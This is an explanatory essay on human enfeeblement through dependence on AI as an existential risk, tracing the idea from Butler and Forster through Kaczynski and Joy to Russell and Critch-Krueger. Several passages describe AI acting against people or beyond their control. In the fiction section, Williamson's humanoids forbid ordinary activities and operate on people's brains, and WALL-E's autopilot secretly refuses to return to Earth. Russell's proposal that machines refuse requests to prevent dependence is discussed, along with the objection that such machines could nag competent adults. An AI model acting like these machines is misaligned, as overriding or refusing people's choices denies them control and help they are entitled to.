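# Human Enfeeblement Through Dependence on AI as an Existential Risk

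## What enfeeblement means and how it differs from related dangers

Human enfeeblement is one of the long-term dangers that researchers associate with artificial intelligence (AI). It happens when a society, by relying on machines, loses the competence people need to understand, direct or maintain their civilization. Lists of AI dangers usually place it beside more violent ones, such as new weapons or systems that escape their operators, but enfeeblement can happen without an attack or a malfunction. People hand over work because the machines do it well, and over time they lose the ability to do or check it themselves.

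According to Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the danger its usual name, enfeeblement, but writers use the word in more than one sense. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, describe humanity losing know-how as it delegates more and more important functions to machines, until it cannot govern itself and depends on them completely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a gradual erosion through countless small decisions to delegate, which begins with individuals and reaches society as organizations automate. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, use the word in a broader and milder sense, for people becoming physically or mentally weaker because of help or interference from AI. They treat this as a hazardous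 condition that makes other disasters more likely, since people with impaired judgment may mismanage the dangerous technologies that earlier generations left them.

Such differences are common in the field. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and found that writers used the same word for different problems and different words for the same problem. Its category for loss of human agency includes both people who feel disempowered and people who become cognitively enfeebled. That grouping is reasonable for a catalogue, but it combines loss of power with loss of skill, and much of the argument about enfeeblement is over which of the two matters.

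### The chain from delegation to dependence

Delegation means letting an AI system do a task or make a decision that a person would otherwise handle. According to the enfeeblement argument, delegation can set off a chain of further losses. For example, a city's water company might let an AI system set pump pressures and chemical doses because the system makes fewer errors and costs less. The engineers who used to choose the settings now monitor the system, and after a few years without problems they stop paying close attention. The company hires fewer engineers, and the local college closes its course because few students will spend years learning what a machine already does better. The institutions then lose knowledge as the last experienced staff retire without having written down everything they know, the manuals go out of date, and public inspectors no longer know which questions to ask.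 Eventually the city cannot run its water supply without the AI system or judge whether the system runs it well.

Enfeeblement is the loss of human competence, through dependence on AI, in power, medicine, farming, finance and government at once, with no competent outsiders left to call. If only one city lost this competence, engineers from elsewhere could fix the problem.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a version of this chain and focuses mainly on incentives. As problems grow faster and more complex, people give up functions out of convenience, and relying even more on AI may be the only workable way to handle the resulting complexity. In a world where machines do nearly all intellectual labor, people have little reason to acquire knowledge or practise skills. Every step can follow from a sensible choice, as it does for the water company, the college and the student.

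None of the links is inevitable, however. The company could hold monthly drills in manual operation, or the city could pay for the college course as insurance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that delegation alone does not amount to a loss of human agency, because people may keep real decision rights, alternatives to the system they use, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Anyone who argues for the full chain has to explain why those protections would fail.

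The loss of judgment deserves as much attention as the loss of practical skill. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, people who rely on AI for complex choices may lose the ability to recognize when its recommendations are inappropriate. A city that cannot run its pumps will at least look for help if it can tell that the water is getting worse, but a society that has lost that judgment would not recognize the problem on its own.

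### Understanding, steering and sustaining

This competence consists of three abilities. Understanding means knowing enough about how life-supporting systems work to tell whether they are working well. Steering means being able to change the goals those systems serve and make the change take effect. Sustaining means being able to keep essential services going, by human effort if necessary.

People can lose the ability to understand, sustain or steer a system without losing the other two. Shareholders can steer a chip factory by replacing its managers, even if they don't know how to make a chip and couldn't keep the factory running themselves. A crew can keep an old boiler running by following a procedure whose reasons everybody has forgotten. An engineer living under a dictatorship may understand the national grid and be able to repair it, but have no say in who gets the electricity.

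Critch and Krueger draw a related distinction between comprehension, instruction and control. In their example, a chief executive, Alice, delegates to an employee, Bob. Alice needs to roughly understand what Bob can do, explain her wishes to him, and be able to revoke his access if he behaves erratically. These needs all concern how Alice manages Bob while he works for her. They don't cover the ability to sustain, which here means that someone at the company could do Bob's job after he left.

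How much of each ability a society needs is harder to determine, and nobody has proposed a threshold, though it is certainly far less than universal expertise. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) compares the situation to democracy, where citizens delegate lawmaking to representatives but remain in charge as long as journalism, courts, opposition parties and education preserve their ability to criticize and replace those representatives. The equivalent for AI is a society in which some people can build the systems, others can interpret them, those affected can challenge them, and institutions can revise them. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise hold that meaningful agency does not require people to supervise every action or understand every component. A country where very few people can repair an electrical transformer is therefore not enfeebled, as long as there are enough of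 them and everyone else can find them.

### Deskilling, disempowerment and stagnation

Three other terms overlap with enfeeblement.

Deskilling is the loss of a particular skill by a person or occupation that no longer practises it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes a narrow form, in which people always hand one type of task to a machine first, so that skill decays while others survive. Deskilling is common and often does little harm. Enfeeblement would require deskilling in many essential fields at once, including teaching and research, which people would otherwise use to recover lost skills.

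Disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture, whether or not people keep their skills. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes disempowered people as "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Loss of control usually concerns the AI systems themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term only for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and lists the weakening of critical thinking separately, under risks to human autonomy. Enfeeblement could occur even if AI systems carried out every order faithfully, because people could still lose the competence to give orders.

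Permanent stagnation is a future in which humanity survives but never reaches a much higher level of development.

Kelmar, an invented island country of two million people, illustrates the differences. AI systems run its power, water, hospitals and ports, along with most of its civil service.

Suppose first that the islanders are skilled but powerless. Every spring they switch the machines off for a week and run everything competently by hand. But AI-run companies own the ports and the farmland, and they get the budget they prefer however parliament votes. Kelmar is disempowered but not enfeebled, because its people would know how to use power if they ever regained it.

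In another case, parliament has full formal command, but the islanders have lost the knowledge they need. The systems obey every law, but members cannot foresee what any law will do, so they ask the systems for advice and adopt it. In a blackout, no one on the island could restart the grid. This is enfeeblement with formal power intact, though it is the least clear-cut case because parliament has little real power if the machines in effect write their own orders. Sienicki and Sienicki allow that formal authority can persist after effective influence has gone.

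If the islanders of Kelmar lack both skills and control of their country, each problem makes the other harder to fix. They could not run the country if they won it back, and they have no say over the schools that might teach them how.

Finally, imagine islanders who understand their systems, could run them unaided, and get what they vote for, but in every generation vote to keep things as they are. They attempt no new science and settle nowhere new. Kelmar has stagnated, although its people are neither enfeebled nor disempowered. People could disagree about whether that would be a tragedy or simply a choice.

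For Rousse, the gravest loss is the capacity to care, which consists of several skills that people keep only by practising them: being moved by things that matter, putting a concern into words, committing to it without guarantees, and coordinating with others around it. By that measure, even the competent, self-governing islanders could be enfeebled if nothing mattered to them any more. This widens the concept of enfeeblement considerably, and evidence about practical skills would not settle whether people had lost the capacity to care.

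### When a loss counts as existential

The phrase "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 2002 paper *Existential Risks* sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). A terminal outcome either annihilates its victims or permanently harms them so badly that they can mostly no longer live the life they hoped for. An existential risk is both global and terminal, so the bad outcome would either annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A conventional world war, or a monstrous regime that lasted ten years, falls outside the definition because humanity could eventually recover.

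Bostrom then distinguished four kinds of existential disaster. A bang is a sudden extinction. In a crunch, human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity, a stage far beyond present human limits. A shriek is a posthuman future that contains only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable, and a whimper is a posthuman future that gradually and irrevocably loses what people value. Bostrom suggested that one possible cause of a crunch was a static social equilibrium that stops technological progress. He thought crunches much less probable than bangs.

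Critch and Krueger quote plainer categories from a 2013 paper by Bostrom, two of which bear on enfeeblement. In permanent stagnation, civilization "fails to reach technological maturity", which is roughly the highest level of productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve. In flawed realization, civilization reaches maturity, but "in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed". An enfeebled humanity could fit either category. If the machines only kept existing services going, the result would be stagnation. If they kept advancing on their own while people lived as their dependents, technology might fully mature, and the result would be a flawed realization.

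In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a shorter definition of an existential catastrophe, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and defines an existential risk as one that threatens that potential. A new dark age, however terrible, does not qualify if it ends. Ord groups the catastrophes by the outcome they make permanent: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or a world whose civilization is intact but has little or no value. In a passage that Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes, Ord extends "humanity" beyond the biological species to any new kinds of moral agents that people bring into being. Under this definition, a future of helpless humans and flourishing AI successors would be hard to classify.

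Under both philosophers' definitions a catastrophe need not kill anyone, because they measure the loss against what humanity could have become. The population could be large, healthy and rich. Sienicki and Sienicki make the point with a simple identity. Let E be the event that humanity goes extinct, irreversibly loses its civilizational capacity or permanently loses meaningful agency, and let C be an AI-related disaster on the scale of civilization. Then

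P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

The last term covers futures in which the permanent loss happens without such a disaster, for instance through slow institutional change. Anyone who counts only disasters when estimating existential risk assumes, perhaps without saying so, that this term is zero.

Critch and Krueger use a narrower category in their study of AI risk. They leave out stagnation and flawed realization, partly to avoid arguing about which futures are good enough, and partly because most readers would not expect "existential" to cover such outcomes.

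Permanence is difficult to establish even on the wide definition. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery will never happen, so a claim of permanence needs a reason why recovery would stay out of reach. One possible reason for enfeeblement to be permanent is a dependence ratchet, in which each step of reliance would make the next easier and reversal harder. Another is a tipping point, a level of skill or reliance beyond which a system moves by itself towards a different lasting state. Relearning and selective refusal could make permanent enfeeblement less likely. Relearning means recovering a lost competence from residual memory, records, teachers or fresh experiment. Selective refusal is a community's deliberate choice to do without technologies that its neighbours use, which might preserve skills that everyone else had dropped.

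Whether enfeeblement counts as an existential catastrophe also depends on the definition. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys rival definitions, including one based on lost potential and one based on lost expected value. Potential is what humanity could still achieve, while expected value is the average value of its possible futures, weighted by their probability. A society that depends on AI but still has its libraries, and children as bright as ever, could in principle relearn everything, so it keeps much of its potential. But if it will almost certainly never try, it has lost most of its expected value. Its condition may therefore be a catastrophe under the second definition and only a bad period under the first.

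### Machines that fail and machines that keep working

The danger could come about in two quite different ways.

In one scenario, a war, a software fault or a shortage of spare parts stops the machines. People who have forgotten how to grow food at scale or keep water clean cannot cope, and many would die. Enfeeblement turns the breakdown into a disaster, since a competent population would have managed. Even so, the event would be existential only if the survivors never rebuilt.

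In the other, the machines keep supplying food and electricity, but people can no longer redirect them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how this might happen without a coup, through a series of small decisions that seem sensible because each saves time or money. Once AI-managed operations set the pace, people need still more AI to keep up, and they end up living in an economy they do not manage. Critch and Krueger observe that "just turn it off" is a fine strategy for many simple machines, but that shutting down a system that food distribution depends on may be politically impossible.

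Precautions against a breakdown do not automatically protect against the loss of steering. Seed stores, printed manuals and hand pumps would help a population through an outage, but they give people no direct say in what AI systems do when the systems are working. They may help indirectly, because a society can credibly threaten to switch off its AI systems only if it can sustain essential services without them for some time. This is one reason why a population's skill and its power are hard to discuss separately.

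### Four views of the danger

There are four broad views on enfeeblement. One, which draws on Russell's account, is that dependence could permanently strip humanity of its competence and is therefore an existential risk in its own right. Another, associated with gradual disempowerment, is that losing influence matters more than losing skill, since even a highly capable population could have no say over the economy or the state. Sceptics consider the scenario implausible because they expect people to notice the decline, keep enough skill in reserve or relearn in time. Others accept that deep and lasting dependence may come, but deny that it would be a catastrophe if people lived well under it.

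## Origins in fiction and early writing about machines

Long before anyone built an electronic computer, writers imagined people who could not live without their machines. These writers disagreed about how people become dependent, what they lose and whether they can recover, and people writing about AI still disagree about the same questions.

### Butler and the machines nobody could afford to destroy

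Samuel Butler, then a young English sheep farmer in New Zealand, made an early version of the argument in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" that the Christchurch newspaper The Press published in June 1863. He applied the ideas of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published four years earlier, to machinery. Butler observed that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants and that people were steadily giving them more power to regulate themselves. He concluded that humans were creating their own successors. Butler discusses dependence carefully, though much of the letter is playful. For example, he treats the pocket watch as a small animal descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century.

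In Butler's account, people and machines need each other. Machines need people to build, fuel and repair them, and people spend more and more of their working lives tending machines. Butler expected people to end up domesticated, much as horses and dogs are, and thought they would probably be better off than before. He then proposed that people immediately destroy every machine. He wrote that if anyone called this impossible, it would prove that "the mischief is already done".

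Almost any society would fail that test, including one that relied on ploughs. Britain in 1863 would have failed it, although its engineers understood steam engines well enough to build more of them. Butler had described dependence without loss of competence. As long as machines need people to maintain them, that work keeps people skilled. He allowed that this might change if machines could reproduce.

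Butler recalled in a later preface that the letter was the first part he wrote of *Erewhon* (1872), his novel about an isolated country that has largely followed the letter's advice. Three chapters present "The Book of the Machines", the treatise that persuaded the Erewhonians to destroy every invention of the previous 271 years. Its author imagines people losing all their tools, knowledge of mechanics and machine-made food at once, and reckons that humanity would die out in six weeks. The loss of knowledge matters a great deal in this example, because people who still understood mechanics could start making tools again. Another Erewhonian replies that machines are simply extra limbs. On this view, a spade lengthens a man's forearm, and relying on it is no more sinister than relying on the arm. Butler had argued this side himself in a second newspaper article.

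The Erewhonians escape their dependence, but the civil wars that follow nearly ruin the country. They still have older tools to rely on, which the ban spares.

### Wells and decline by heredity and class

In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine* (1895), an inventor travels to the year 802,701 and meets the Eloi, small, childlike people who live among ruined palaces and eat fruit. They tire quickly, have forgotten how to make fire, and do nothing while one of them, Weena, nearly drowns. Weena does not know what writing is. In a derelict museum, the traveller finds corroded machines and a library whose books have rotted, so the Eloi could not have learned much from the records even if they had wanted to.

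In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine* (1895), the Time Traveller first thinks the Eloi, the frail people he meets in the distant future, are weak because civilization succeeded too well. Once people had abolished disease, danger and toil, strength and intelligence no longer helped anyone survive, and both declined over many generations. "Security sets a premium on feebleness," he says. He revises the theory after discovering the Morlocks, pale creatures who live underground among machinery. He now supposes that the rich kept the surface for themselves and drove the workers below, until the two classes stopped intermarrying and became separate species. The Morlocks eat the Eloi but still clothe them, perhaps out of old habit.

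Which abilities people keep therefore depends on their class. The traveller thinks the Morlocks have kept more initiative because even excellent machinery takes some thought to run. They clean and oil his time machine after stealing it, and he suspects they partly took it apart to find out what it was for. Butler's letter also implied that people who tend the machines stay more capable than those who only enjoy the results.

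The Eloi have little hope of recovery, because schooling could not reverse an inherited decline. But because Wells's mechanism relies on heredity, it is a poor guide to any danger that might arrive within a few generations. Natural selection works slowly, and Wells gave it 800,000 years. A society that stopped training surgeons could lose surgery within a single lifetime, even if its children were born as intelligent as before. Wells's traveller also admits that even his final theory may be completely wrong.

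### Forster's account of a slow breakdown

*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) describes a decline that happens mainly through habit, upbringing and the way people divide up knowledge. The Machine is a worldwide system that supplies food, air, medicine, music and conversation to people who live alone in identical underground rooms. Vashti, a lecturer, hardly ever leaves hers. She owns one book, the Book of the Machine, which tells her which button to press for any need. Her son Kuno lives on the other side of the earth and wants to see the surface for himself.

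These people have given up one ability after another, usually for comfort, though no enemy has conquered them. They have lost their physical strength, and officials kill infants who look likely to grow strong. When a passenger boarding an airship drops his copy of the Book, he feels the muscles of his arm and leaves the Book where it fell. Later the authorities abolish the respirators that people need to visit the surface. Some lecturers object at first, then find that they can compile a good lecture on the sea from earlier ones. A celebrated speaker tells his audience to distrust first-hand ideas. Without respirators, people have no lawful way to visit the surface, and because they no longer look at things for themselves, they cannot check what others tell them.

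People also lose their understanding of the Machine, even though everyone works hard. Its designers left full directions when they died, and each of their successors mastered a portion. The better people knew their own duties, the less they knew about their neighbours', until "there was not one who understood the monster as a whole". Nobody controls how the Machine develops, either. A Central Committee announces each major change, but Forster describes it as yielding to pressures whose origin nobody knows.

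Specialization alone would not have this effect, but Forster's world has no one who specializes in making the parts work together.

For a long time the Mending Apparatus, an automatic repair system, makes the ignorance harmless. It still works well when Kuno, who has built up his strength by pacing the railway platforms and holding a pillow at arm's length, climbs an old ventilation shaft and breaks through to the open air. The Apparatus repairs the gap he made in the tunnel wall, and its long white worms come up the shaft and drag him back underground. While the Apparatus works, people have no reason to practise repair, and when it starts to fail nobody knows how to mend it. Forster's machines no longer need human nurses, which removes the safeguard that remained in Butler's letter.

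The first fault Vashti notices is a gasping sound in her music. She complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to deal with it shortly. When she threatens to go to the Central Committee, she learns that it accepts complaints only through the committee she is complaining about. She asks whether other people have complained, and the committee refuses to answer. A friend hears a jarring noise and cannot tell whether it comes from the wall or her own head. Each of them knows about one fault, but neither can find out how many there are.

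People complain bitterly about the stinking bath water, the mouldy artificial fruit and the poetry machine's bad rhymes, but each time they get used to the fault and forget it. Vashti comes to hear the gasps as part of the melody. Once people have accepted a fault, they no longer treat it as a warning, so the Machine can deteriorate a long way before they see an emergency. By this time most of them also worship the Machine, and Vashti laughs when Kuno tells her it is stopping. Anyone who refuses to worship it risks Homelessness, which means expulsion to the surface and, as far as anyone knows, death.

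One day the beds fail to appear anywhere in the world. People do complain about that, and the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. The light dims and the air turns foul. People talk of emergency measures, and someone asks the inhabitants of Sumatra to familiarize themselves with the central power station, which is far away in France. This is the story's only attempt at relearning. Then the communication system fails without warning. The hum that people have heard since birth stops, and the silence alone kills thousands. The rest, including Vashti and Kuno, die in the dark.

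Some people survive on the surface, however. Kuno saw a woman living there during his escape, and just before he dies he tells Vashti that he has known people who are hiding there until the civilization below them ends. By expelling people to the surface, the authorities may have preserved a population that can live without the Machine. By Toby Ord's definition, the collapse would not be an existential catastrophe if those survivors eventually rebuilt civilization. Forster doesn't say whether they do. Vashti fears that some fool will start the Machine again, and Kuno answers that humanity has learned its lesson. If the lesson is never to build complex machinery again, humanity could stagnate permanently.

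The plot of Forster's "The Machine Stops" depends on convenient assumptions: one Machine serves the whole world, a failure at its centre is fatal everywhere, and the repair system has no backup. Forster never explains what causes the failure. With several independent Machines, the people in one could have noticed another failing and sent help. Even so, Stuart Russell later used the story to explain what he meant by enfeeblement.

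### From "Twilight" to WALL-E

In John W. Campbell's short story "Twilight" (1934), the machines that run the cities never break down. A traveller from the year 3059 goes seven million years into the future and finds cities that still light and repair themselves for the few people left. These people are gentle and have excellent brains, but they have lost their curiosity. Their ancestors built machines that could think, but somebody switched those off long ago and no one knows how to start them again. Unlike the people in Forster's story, Campbell's will never face a failure that shows them something is wrong and forces them to learn, and they are not curious enough to learn without one. Instead of trying to teach them, the traveller orders the machines to build a machine with the curiosity that people have lost, so any recovery would come from humanity's successors.

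In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots called humanoids arrive in an ordinary town whose people would gladly go on doing things for themselves. The humanoids have instructions to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They interpret harm so broadly that they forbid driving and cooking, and they operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. Their inventor, Sledge, tries to destroy the distant machine that controls them, but he fails and they operate on him as well. The townspeople are competent when the humanoids arrive, so lost skill cannot explain how they lost power. Their skills will presumably fade afterwards, because the humanoids will not let them practise. Manuals and emergency drills would not save the town, since the humanoids could ban them.

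In Isaac Asimov's "The Feeling of Power" (1958), people have relied on computers for so long that generals and politicians are astonished to see a man multiply on paper. Myron Aub, a low-ranking technician, has recovered arithmetic as a hobby by studying how ancient computers worked. Asimov makes this believable by choosing a skill that is unusually easy to recover, since the old machines still contain the method and officials can check each of Aub's answers against a pocket computer within seconds. Surgery would be harder to reinvent because mistakes would take longer to discover and would injure patients. Recovering arithmetic also doesn't free anyone, because the government is at war and wants to put human calculators in missiles, where they would be cheaper than computers. Aub kills himself in protest against this use of his work.

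The Pixar film *WALL-E* (2008) has the most hopeful ending. People left a rubbish-covered Earth on a cruise that was meant to be short, but 700 years later their descendants still live on the starship, lying in floating chairs in front of screens. The captain leaves the steering to an autopilot, which follows a secret order never to return to Earth. When a living plant turns up, he realizes that Earth can support life again. He reads about farming in the ship's archive, struggles to his feet and switches the autopilot to manual.

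Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors later used the film WALL-E to illustrate enfeeblement. HiLoBooks, introducing a 2015 serialization of Forster's story, credited him with foreseeing a "WALL-E-type dystopia". The two societies are alike, but the starship's passengers have a readable archive and a manual switch that still works, while Vashti, in Forster's story, has neither. The film also leaves the hardest part, in which people who could barely stand learn to feed themselves, to the closing credits.

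### Kaczynski's argument and Bill Joy's article

In the 1990s the idea reached technologists through a terrorist's manifesto against industrial society, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, which The Washington Post printed in September 1995. Its author, Theodore Kaczynski, was a former mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, who carried out a series of bombings between 1978 and 1995. According to the newspaper's introductory note, the authorities had implicated him in three murders and 16 bombings. He had threatened to send another bomb unless the Post or The New York Times published the text, and the Attorney General and the director of the FBI recommended publication. Kaczynski pleaded guilty in 1998 and received a life sentence.

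In a passage that Wired later reprinted, Kaczynski asks readers to suppose that computer scientists succeed in building intelligent machines that can do everything better than people can. In his scenario, people let the machines make more decisions as society grows more complicated, because the results are better. Eventually the decisions needed to keep the system running become too complex for people to make intelligently. The machines then have effective control, although they never seized it and nobody decided to hand it over. People cannot switch the machines off, because they depend on them so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide".

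Butler's letter ends with a similar conclusion, but Kaczynski explains more clearly why people might be unable to go back. His reason also differs from Forster's. Vashti's society has forgotten how its system works, which relearning could fix. In the society Kaczynski describes, people might keep every skill they had ever possessed and still find the work too complex, or too much to do by hand in the time available.

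Kaczynski's argument is weakest where it treats turning off the machines as a single act that stops them all at once and replaces them with nothing. A society might instead withdraw from one system at a time, keep simpler equipment in reserve, or rebuild its power grid so that people could run it. His conclusion holds only if every gradual route is also closed, and he gives no evidence of that in the passage. Researchers have since built models of when reliance becomes irreversible.

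Kaczynski also considers a future in which people keep control of the machines. He expects a small elite to run the large systems while everyone else manages a few private devices. He thinks that if the elite were kind, the majority might live contentedly as something like domestic animals. Butler had also compared people's future to that of domestic animals, but with machines as their owners.

Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the argument to a technical readership in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He traced his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil at a conference. Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* quoted Kaczynski's passage under the heading "The New Luddite Challenge" and named its author only afterwards. Joy found it the most troubling passage in the book. One of Kaczynski's bombs had badly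 injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy condemned the crimes without reservation, but he thought the reasoning had some merit. He showed the quotation to friends and watched their reactions when they found out who had written it.

He then reprinted the passage in the April 2000 issue of Wired, a magazine with many readers in the computer industry. Engineers who would have ignored the manifesto now had to consider its argument because a respected colleague had presented it. The article was also used in teaching. Discussion questions on Oregon State University's engineering website, which give an access date of 2012, ask students to summarize Joy's thesis and identify his ethical principles.

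Dependence was only a small part of Joy's case. He worried most about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, especially inventions that could copy themselves, and he urged researchers to give up the most dangerous work. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that such developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. They mainly disputed whether to stop inventing things, rather than the question Kaczynski had raised of whether people could stop using machines they already relied on.

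### What fiction can and cannot contribute

None of these stories is evidence that enfeeblement is likely. The authors chose their endings for effect, and a detailed plot can make an outcome feel more probable while each added detail makes that exact sequence less so. Forster's catastrophe, for instance, needs at least six things to happen:

- the whole world comes to depend on one system;
- nobody understands that system as a whole;
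- repair becomes automatic, with no human backup;
- people get used to the faults;
- they fail to relearn in time;
- the survivors never rebuild.

If each of these six steps had a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of the full sequence would be 0.7 to the sixth power, or about 12%. This shows only how a chain of individually plausible steps can be fairly improbable as a whole. The 12% is not an estimate of the danger, because the 70% is invented and other sequences could lead to the same result.

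The number of such stories adds little evidence for the risk, because the writers read and sometimes edited one another's work. Campbell, for example, edited *Astounding Science Fiction* when it published "With Folded Hands".

A story can supply a mechanism specific enough to test. Forster's plot suggests that people stop reporting faults once they get used to them, and that technicians who rely on automatic repair lose the ability to fix the repair system. Researchers could look for both effects in maintenance records or create them in experiments. Asimov's story raises the question of which lost techniques people can reconstruct from surviving equipment, which historians can study in real cases. Readers can also use the plots to think about precautions by asking at each step what would have changed the outcome. For example, Vashti's neighbours might have acted years earlier if the Committee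 of the Mending Apparatus had published its list of complaints.

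## The case that enfeeblement is an existential risk

*Human Compatible* (2019), by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, is mainly about machines that pursue the wrong goals. In his passage on enfeeblement, Russell assumes that engineers have solved this problem, and that AI systems do what people want and can take over nearly all human work. He thinks people might then stop learning how to run their own civilization, and that later generations would find this very hard to undo.

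### A trillion person-years of learning

In Russell's account, civilization has lasted only because each generation has taught the next. Written records help, but a manual on bridge design does nothing until somebody reads and understands it. He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years on learning and teaching. The estimate starts from the more than 100 billion people who have ever lived, and it implies an average of about ten years each:

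100 billion people × 10 years = 1 trillion person-years.

Ten years of learning per person is a rough figure. In most past societies, a large share of children died young, while the survivors spent much longer than ten years learning to speak, farm, cook and make tools. The argument doesn't depend on the exact number, only on the learning having to be repeated, because every child starts with none of this knowledge. About 130 million babies are born each year, so at ten years each, they need another 1.3 billion person-years of learning.

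AI could end this arrangement because a machine can act on what it stores. An AI system could store everything in the bridge manual and also design the bridge, without any person having to learn what the manual says.

In a 2020 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell said people did all that learning because they had to, and things would have fallen apart otherwise. Societies also built up customs that reward learning, from school grades to Nobel Prizes. Russell thinks these customs exist mostly because skilled people are useful, rather than because of the Enlightenment. If skill stopped being useful, he thought the customs might "decay very rapidly unless we take steps to avoid it".

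He offered children raised by wolves as an extreme case. Those who survive have some survival skills, but they don't speak, write poetry or try to learn physics, so he concluded that scientific curiosity is a product of culture and could disappear with it. The comparison supports only part of his argument. Such children had no human company, whereas children in an automated society would still have families, language and probably excellent teachers. They might still be curious even if they never learned advanced engineering.

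Handing work over to AI could bring very large economic gains. The podcast's introduction, which summarizes *Human Compatible*, supposes that AI automates almost all existing labor and raises everyone's standard of living to that of an American at the 90th percentile. World output would rise nearly tenfold. The gain would be about $675 trillion a year, worth $13,500 trillion today if future income is discounted at 5% a year. Few governments seem likely to give that up to preserve people's habit of study.

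Individuals would face a similar choice on a smaller scale. Suppose a 17-year-old is deciding whether to spend eight years becoming a structural engineer when an AI system already does the job better and almost for free. Her decision makes practically no difference to whether humanity keeps the skill, and the training would demand a great deal of her, so she sensibly does something else. If everyone in her position reasons the same way, nobody learns structural engineering, even if all of them would have preferred a world in which some people did. Russell calls this a tragedy of the commons, a situation in which sensible individual choices ruin something that everyone shares.

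Russell regards the result as a disaster in itself, whether or not it leads to further harm. He told the interviewer that nuclear war and climate change would be disasters, and that a human race that had lost its purpose would be another. He said Forster's "The Machine Stops" explores this outcome well. In the book, he compares people in this position to passengers on an endless cruise run by machines, as in *WALL-E*.

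### Machines that decline to help

Russell's remedy comes from his general proposal for safe AI. As 80,000 Hours summarizes it, a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences. It should start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them mainly from how people behave. Russell argues that people, in the long run, do not want to become overly dependent and lose their abilities. A machine that had learned this preference would sometimes refuse to help. His example is a machine that tells a person to tie their own shoelaces, as parents do when a child is old enough to learn.

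This would work well when a student asks a tutoring system for the answer to a geometry problem and gets a hint instead. It is harder to apply widely, partly because the machine learns what people want by watching them. If they nearly always choose the quick answer, it might reasonably infer that they care more about speed than about learning. To reach Russell's conclusion, it would have to give more weight to other evidence, such as people's regrets, their New Year's resolutions and what they want for their children. Programmers would have to decide how much weight, and too much would produce a machine that nags competent adults.

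People could also use a different machine. A student with homework due in the morning will open an assistant that gives answers, and a company whose product refuses reasonable requests will lose customers. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) propose something close to Russell's remedy, in which AI systems would give feedback that exercises users' memory and critical thinking, and would encourage people to use them less. They see no economic incentive for AI companies to do this, especially to encourage less use, so they call for public information campaigns and regulation.

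Russell anticipated much of this. He wrote that machines may well say no, but that short-sighted people may not accept the answer. He concluded that the solution would have to be more cultural than technical, and that people would need to value ability and independence for their own sake. In the interview he asked what sort of education could persuade people to make the effort once the old reasons had gone, but he had no detailed answer. His remedy is therefore best read as a condition that safe machines should meet, which leaves open whether people would choose such machines.

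### Enfeeblement as a cause of other disasters

Critch and Krueger also treat enfeeblement as dangerous, but for a different reason. They focus mainly on human extinction and sort the ways AI could cause it into two tiers. The first tier covers the release of an AI technology that is both misaligned (its effects conflict with human interests) and "prepotent" (it would transform the world at least as much as humanity has, and people could not stop it). The second covers social conditions that make such a release more likely. Enfeeblement, labeled "Type 2c", is one of four such conditions. The others are unsafe races between developers, economic displacement and poor public discussion of the danger.

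The two researchers list five ways in which a society could release such a technology, and they expect enfeeblement to make four of them more likely. Several groups might build it without coordinating, or its makers might underestimate its power, fail to notice that it is misaligned, or release it by accident. These are all mistakes, and people with weakened judgment make more mistakes. The fifth way is that somebody releases the technology on purpose, which does not require poor judgment of the same kind. Weakened judgment could also lead to disasters that have nothing to do with AI. For example, a country could inherit nuclear weapons from more competent generations but have officers who cannot tell a false alarm from a real attack.

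This version of the argument needs fewer assumptions than Russell's. A loss of competence that reversed after fifty years would not fit Russell's description of an endless cruise, but it would last long enough for a fatal mistake. Critch and Krueger also don't have to show that a comfortable, dependent life is bad, since almost everyone agrees that extinction is. They describe enfeeblement as a serious risk to the value of human society. But their definition of "existential" excludes futures that are merely suboptimal, so Russell's cruise would count as an existential catastrophe only if it led to extinction.

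To guard against enfeeblement, "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" proposes that societies agree on measures of human ability and track them over time, so that any widespread decline would be noticeable. The proposed measures include attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory, interpersonal skills and physical health. The paper points out that most existing research on how media technology affects people is observational, which makes it hard to base policy on. If heavy users of an AI assistant had short attention spans, the assistant might have shortened them, or people who already struggled to concentrate might have been more likely to use it. An experiment that randomly assigned people to use the assistant or go without it could separate the two explanations, but few people would agree to go without it for ten years.

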